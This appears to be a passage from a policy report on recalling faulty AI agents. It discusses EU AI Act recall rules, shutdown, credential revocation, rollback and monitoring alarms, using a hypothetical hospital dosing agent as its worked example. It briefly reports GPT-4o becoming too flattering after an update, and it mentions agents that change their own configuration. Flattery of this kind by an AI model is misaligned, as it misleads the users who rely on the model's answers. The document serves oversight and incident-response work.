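*Article 3* in the European Commission's text of the Act defines the recall of an AI system as any measure that aims to return it to the provider, take it out of service or disable its use. Under this definition, a company can recall an agent by switching it off remotely. The definition is wider than the one in SAMR's consumer rules because it does not require a defect.

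The definition is also narrower because it covers only systems made available to "deployers". A hospital that runs an agent is a deployer, but the Act excludes people who use AI for personal purposes, such as a traveller who uses an agent to book his own train ticket. The July shutdowns on Doubao and Qwen would probably fall outside the definition for that reason, even though the companies disabled the agents.

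The European Commission's *Article 20* requires the provider to act first. A provider with reason to think that its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell distributors and deployers. If the system also endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must immediately investigate the causes, together with any deployer who reported the problem, and inform the authorities. Under the European Commission's *Article 83*, even a high-risk system that works well can face recall if its provider persistently fails to make the technical documentation available.

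Article 79 also requires national authorities to evaluate an AI system when they have good reason to think it dangerous. If the system breaks the Act, they must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, with a deadline of no more than 15 working days. The company must do this for every affected system it has supplied in the EU. If it doesn't, the authority can restrict or recall the system on its national market.

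Most of this does not yet apply to high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties in Article 20 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by EU product safety law, such as AI in medical devices. Systems already on the market by those dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, which may happen soon for an agent.

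Article 79 has applied since 2 August 2026, but according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, enforcement currently covers only general-purpose models, prohibited practices, transparency and AI literacy. An authority could already act against a system that uses a prohibited practice, but could not yet recall a hospital agent for failing the high-risk requirements.

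The 2026 regulation also gives the EU's AI Office sole charge of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The office can order a company to keep all data and documents needed to check compliance, and can impose daily penalties on companies that ignore its orders.

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission has had enforcement powers over providers of the most advanced models since August 2026. But recalling a model because of one faulty agent could stop every other agent that depends on the same model.

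### Proposals for pulling back AI already in use

*Deployment Corrections* (2023) recommends that developers of the most advanced models prepare ways to restrict a model quickly after release. The options range from blocking one user to shutting the model down completely, with limits on the number of requests or on particular functions in between. These intermediate options suit agents best. A provider could take away an agent's payment tool, or let it propose actions without carrying them out. Developers would probably also hesitate less to use these limits than a full shutdown, which can break their customers' products.

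The proposal predates most of today's agents and concerns catastrophic risks from models that developers host themselves. It helps less with agents that run on a customer's machine, or with actions an agent has already taken. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) addresses more of these cases by describing systems that could be built around agents. These include an identifier for each instance, meaning an agent as it runs for one user with its own memory and tools. This is more precise than a code for a whole product, which China's digital identities might turn out to be. The paper also proposes revocable certificates and "rollbacks" that void or undo an agent's actions.

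Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, deal with finding the cause of a failure and list the records that investigators need. Together with existing recall law, these proposals suggest the following procedure:

| Step | Who would act | Closest model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and report | Users and provider | Adverse-event reports for medical devices |
| 2. Decide whether there is a defect | Provider, then regulator | Medical device recalls |
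| 3. Find the affected versions and users | Provider | Car identification numbers and update filings |
| 4. Stop new tasks | Provider or user | *Deployment Corrections* |
| 5. Revoke credentials | Whoever issued them | Chan and colleagues on certificates |
| 6. Handle tasks under way | Users' staff | No close model |
| 7. Repair, roll back or disable | Provider | Recalls of cars by software update |
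| 8. Trace and undo past actions | Users, with the provider's logs | Chan and colleagues on rollbacks |
| 9. Preserve logs and users' data | Everyone, from the first report | Ezell and colleagues |
| 10. Test | Provider and an outside tester | Approval tests for medical devices |
| 11. Restore service | Provider, with the regulator's agreement | *Deployment Corrections* |

### A hypothetical fault in 40 hospitals

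A hypothetical agent orders medicines in 40 hospitals. A doctor chooses the drug, and the agent works out the dose from the patient's weight, prepares the order for signature and sends it to the pharmacy. The agent handles 500 orders a day at each hospital, or 20,000 in all. After an update, one order in 2,000 is wrong and gets past the doctor who signs it, which makes 10 wrong orders a day.

The cause, unknown at first, is a confusion of units. One order in 100 involves a weight recorded in *jin*, a Chinese unit of half a kilogram. The agent usually converts the weight, but one time in 20 it reads *jin* as kilograms. A 20-kilogram child, recorded as 40 *jin*, then gets the dose for a 40-kilogram patient.

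If this agent counted as a medical device in China, the drug regulators could order its recall. Otherwise, the hospitals would depend mainly on their contracts.

### Detecting the fault

No single hospital is likely to notice the pattern quickly. Each has a wrong order about once every four days, and in the first week around seven of the 40 hospitals have none. A pharmacist who sees one doubled dose may assume it is a typing mistake. Someone who sees all 70 wrong orders from that week would notice that nearly every dose is exactly twice what it should be. The hospitals therefore need to send their reports to one place and include errors that a pharmacist caught in time.

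Automatic alarms would need careful settings. In one scenario in *Deployment Corrections*, a model's service shuts down temporarily when customers mark more than 3% of its answers as unsatisfactory. The medicine agent is wrong in only 0.05% of its orders, so the same alarm would not go off. An alarm that goes off when pharmacists halve doses would work much better, but someone has to think of it beforehand.

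The AI Act's reporting deadlines also look slow for this case. Under *Article 73*, providers of high-risk systems must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for certain very serious or widespread cases. In 15 days the agent would send 150 wrong orders. Most incidents involving AI that is itself a medical device fall under other rules. Article 73 also lets a provider send an incomplete report first and the rest later, which is worth copying.

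It is less clear what the report should contain. Ezell and colleagues recommend including the exact versions of the model and the system, the tools involved and a redacted log. The log matters because the dose in the final order looks ordinary, and the agent made the mistake several steps earlier, when it read the weight. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a study with 23 experts, finds that existing approaches to incident reporting do not capture such multi-step incidents well, and that there is no reporting standard for security incidents involving agents.

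*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) identifies more general questions that are still open, such as which incidents companies should have to report and how much information they should give at each stage. A Chinese regulator could adapt the European Commission's draft template for reporting serious incidents.

### Deciding that there is a defect

An error rate of one in 2,000 is not obviously a defect, since doctors make mistakes too. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) reports that the field has no agreed definition of failure. The review recommends stating together what counts as a failure, the conditions in which the system should work and the evidence for the claim. The provider could promise, for instance, that no more than one dose in 10,000 will be off by over 10% for inpatients of any age. The regulator could then hold the provider to that figure, as with a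 scan reader's registered accuracy.

The agent's behaviour also varies between runs. An engineer who reruns an order that went wrong has a 95% chance of getting the right dose, and may conclude that the hospital made the mistake. The engineer would need about 60 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* proposes "all-of-k" reporting, which counts a case as a success only if the agent gets every one of several attempts right. The agent is right 95% of the time on orders in *jin*, but it would get ten attempts in a row right only about 60% of the time.

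It may also be unclear who is to blame. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into the design of the system, the context in which it works and the agent's own errors in handling information. The *jin* fault involves all three. The developer did not build in a check on units, the hospitals mixed two units in their records, and the model misread a number. If the update replaced the model, its supplier may be partly responsible too. Each of these parties could have prevented the harm, but each can also blame the others for it.

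Even a developer with full access may struggle to find the cause, and hospitals can't wait weeks for the analysis. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o too flattering, OpenAI said that changes that had each looked beneficial might have caused the problem in combination.

The simplest approach would be to make the company that supplies the finished agent responsible for the recall, whatever caused the fault, and let it recover the costs from others later. China's device rules already work roughly this way. The company should also have to tell the model's supplier, because other agents built on the same model may have the same fault. Hospitals may still be slow to report a fault if doing so exposes their own untidy records. Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reporting like that used in aviation, which would help, but other hospitals should still learn of the fault.

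### Finding and stopping every copy

The provider next needs a list of which hospitals run the faulty version, just as a carmaker can look up which cars have a given software version. An agent's version has to include its model, instructions and tools. Some agents change their own configuration as they work, so two hospitals that installed the same update may no longer have the same agent. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends treating each such change the agent keeps as a versioned repair, then retesting the agent.

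For a self-installed agent such as OpenClaw, there may be no list. Chan and colleagues point out that no intermediary can monitor agents that people run locally, but that those who deal with such agents can report incidents. A railway might notice a wave of duplicate bookings on its website before any of the owners did. It could then refuse bookings from the faulty version if the agents identified themselves.

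On the seventh day, the provider of the medicine agent tells all 40 hospitals to stop using it. By then there are about 70 wrong orders to trace. But stopping the agent can hurt patients too. If a doctor needs three minutes to do each order by hand, each hospital needs 25 extra hours of doctors' time a day. If tired doctors then got one order in 500 wrong, the 40 hospitals would have 40 wrong orders a day instead of the agent's 10.

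The hospitals and the provider should therefore agree on a fallback in advance. *Deployment Corrections* suggests falling back on an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff, and recommends writing such plans into contracts. In the medicine case, nobody knows at first which orders are safe, so the best immediate measure is probably to let the agent draft orders while a pharmacist recalculates every dose. Once the provider has found the cause, staff need to take over only the orders that give weights in *jin*, about five a day in each hospital.

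Suppose four hospitals miss the stop order, perhaps because the message went to someone who has left. They still handle 2,000 tasks a day between them, so there is still one wrong order a day. These errors may be harder to catch than the earlier ones, because the other hospitals and the regulator believe the problem is over. The provider should count confirmations instead of messages sent, and telephone any hospital that has not replied within the hour.

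A second way to stop the agent is to cancel its credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let it use the model, the patient records and the pharmacy system. The model's supplier can cancel the key to the model, and the hospital's IT department can cancel the login to the pharmacy system. If the agent has created sub-agents to do part of its work, someone has to cancel their credentials too. An identifier linking the sub-agents to the original agent would help to find them.

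The provider could also make the credentials expire every 24 hours unless it renews them. The agents in the four forgotten hospitals would then stop within a day, even if nobody read the message. But if the renewal system broke down, agents that work properly could stop in all 40 hospitals, so hospitals would probably want a grace period and a manual override. Chan and colleagues also propose a separate channel for agents' traffic. A hospital could close that channel while doctors and nurses kept using the pharmacy system.

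All this assumes that the provider cooperates. If it refused, the 15 working days that Article 79 allows would last about three weeks and lead to some 210 more wrong orders. An authority can set a shorter deadline, which ought to be a matter of hours for an agent that gives people medicine. China's drug regulators can already tell hospitals to stop using a defective device immediately.

### Tasks under way

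A recalled agent should not always stop immediately. If each order takes the medicine agent three minutes, it has about 40 orders in progress across all the hospitals at any moment. Stopping it after it has cancelled a patient's old prescription but before it has sent the new one could leave the patient without any medicine.

A sensible rule would let an agent that has only read records drop the task and put the request back in the doctor's queue. If the agent has changed anything, it should stop and pass the task to a person, with a list of completed steps. With one task per hospital on average, staff could deal with these tasks in minutes. A shopping agent with a million users might have thousands of half-finished purchases, so its provider would need to sort them automatically.

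### Repairing the agent or going back to an old version

Restoring the previous version is usually the fastest remedy, but that version may have other flaws. Suppose the medicine agent's previous version overlooks one drug allergy in every 10,000 orders. It would make two errors a day instead of 10, but it might not be safer, because an allergic reaction can kill, whereas many patients would tolerate a double dose of a mild drug. Hospital pharmacists are probably better placed than the provider to judge which version is safer, and they could use the old one on condition that someone checks every patient for allergies.

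The agent's memory may also survive a rollback to an old version. If the faulty version stored "40 kilograms" for the child, the old version will read that as a fact and calculate the same double dose. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that rollback should be a tested procedure, not an informal instruction to restore an earlier prompt. A rollback may have to restore the software, a snapshot of the memory and the right versions of the tools. A provider that tries this for the first time during an emergency may find that the old version can't read the new memory.

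If no version is safe enough, the provider has to disable the agent permanently. That is still a recall under the EU definition, but the hospitals would lose a product they had paid for. They would also need their data back in usable form, including any order templates that doctors had built in the agent.

### Tracing and undoing past orders

Stopping the agent does not help patients whose orders are already in the system. In seven days it has handled 140,000 orders, of which about 70 are wrong. Checking all 140,000 at two minutes each would take nearly 4,700 hours. Once the provider knows that the fault affects only weights in *jin*, the number to check falls to 1,400, which takes about 47 hours, or a little over an hour in each hospital. Finding the cause early therefore saves far more work than hiring more checkers. Until the cause is known, the hospitals can start by checking orders for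 children and for drugs that are most dangerous at double the dose.

What the hospital can do about a wrong order depends on how far it has got:

- If the pharmacy has not prepared the drug, staff can cancel the order.
- If the drug is on the ward, a nurse can take it back.
- If the patient has taken it, a doctor has to examine the patient and treat any harm.

In computer science, a compensating transaction is an action that offsets an earlier one, such as refunding a duplicate train ticket. The medicine agent's errors may need several, because one wrong order can also lead to a wrong bill and an unnecessary delivery from the wholesaler. No compensating transaction exists for drugs that a patient has already taken. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends identifying irreversible actions before switching on an update, and applying stricter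 controls to them. In a hospital, this could mean having a second person check every dose of the most dangerous drugs.

Chan and colleagues warn that making agents' actions easy to undo could create moral hazard, in which developers supervise their agents less carefully because someone else will clean up the mistakes. They suggest countering this with insurance terms, such as requiring users to pay part of the loss. For consumer agents, it would be fairer to charge the provider, since a traveller can do little about an agent's software.

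### Preserving the evidence

This tracing requires logs, which providers often delete on a schedule. Ezell and colleagues note that Anthropic, for example, kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025 and stored none under its agreements with some customers. If the medicine agent's fault had gone unnoticed for 60 days, it would have produced 600 wrong orders, and a provider with a 30-day limit would have lost the logs for half of them. The hospitals would still have the orders, which show the dose but not why the agent chose it.

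The provider should therefore stop deleting logs as soon as it receives a credible report, before anyone has decided whether there is a defect. It should keep the model's inputs and outputs, the instructions, the tool responses, and a record of recent changes. Patients' names need not go to the provider or the regulator, because the logs can carry a code for each patient and only the hospital needs the list that links codes to people.

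Repairs can destroy evidence too. *Article 73* prohibits a provider from altering a system during its investigation in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes, unless it has told the authorities first. A provider can usually repair the system and still preserve the evidence by saving a complete copy of the faulty version first. But it can't save a model that belongs to an outside supplier, who may retire that version the following month, so the contract with the supplier should cover how the version will be preserved.

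### Testing the repair

The provider now has to show that the repaired agent makes fewer than one error in 2,000 orders. If its true error rate were still one in 2,000, the chance of getting *n* independent orders right in a row would be (1 − 1/2,000)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 6,000. So if the agent gets 6,000 independent orders right, the provider can be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 2,000. Statisticians have a shortcut for this called the rule of three, which says that after *n* trials without an error, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*.

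If one error occurs, the provider would need about 9,500 trials with no further error. The trials must also be independent. Running the same 60 orders 100 times each gives 6,000 results, but these are weak evidence of how the agent would perform for patients who differ from those 60. Real errors also tend to cluster, for example when one hospital changes its forms.

The target is also rather lenient. An agent with an error rate just under one in 2,000 would still send almost 10 wrong orders a day, which is why the provider recalled it. Showing that the rate is below one in 20,000, or one wrong order a day, takes about 60,000 error-free trials, equal to three days of normal work across all 40 hospitals.

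A tester who knows the cause of a fault can check the repair with far fewer orders. A random set of 6,000 orders contains only about 60 with a weight in *jin*. If the tester picks 60 such orders directly and the agent gets them all right, the tester can be just as confident as after the random test that this fault no longer causes one error in 2,000 orders. But those 60 orders would not show whether the repair had broken something else, so the provider should run the large random test too.

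Larger samples do not help if the people or programs that mark the answers are too generous. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* compared a cautious method with a naive one in simulations of 3,000 series of updates. When the simulated evaluators were most generous, the naive method led to harm in 2,997 of the 3,000 series, whether the sample size was 5,000 or 80,000. The cautious method never led to harm. In the hospital case, a checker that also confused *jin* with kilograms would pass every double dose, which is a good reason to have an outside pharmacist mark at least some of the orders.

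### Restoring service

The agent should return in stages. Four hospitals could use it first, with a pharmacist checking each order before it takes effect. They would produce 2,000 orders a day and reach 6,000 in three days, without relying on an unproven repair to keep patients safe. If the checks found no errors, the other 36 hospitals could follow, with pharmacists still checking a sample of orders.

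*Deployment Corrections* recommends extensive testing before a model returns, ideally with outside parties, and a very high standard for any model capable of catastrophic failure. The regulator should see the test results before the wider release. Every hospital should learn what the fault was, which dates it covered and how many of that hospital's patients it affected. The provider should issue new credentials only to the repaired version, so that a hospital that missed the first message can't restart the old version by mistake.
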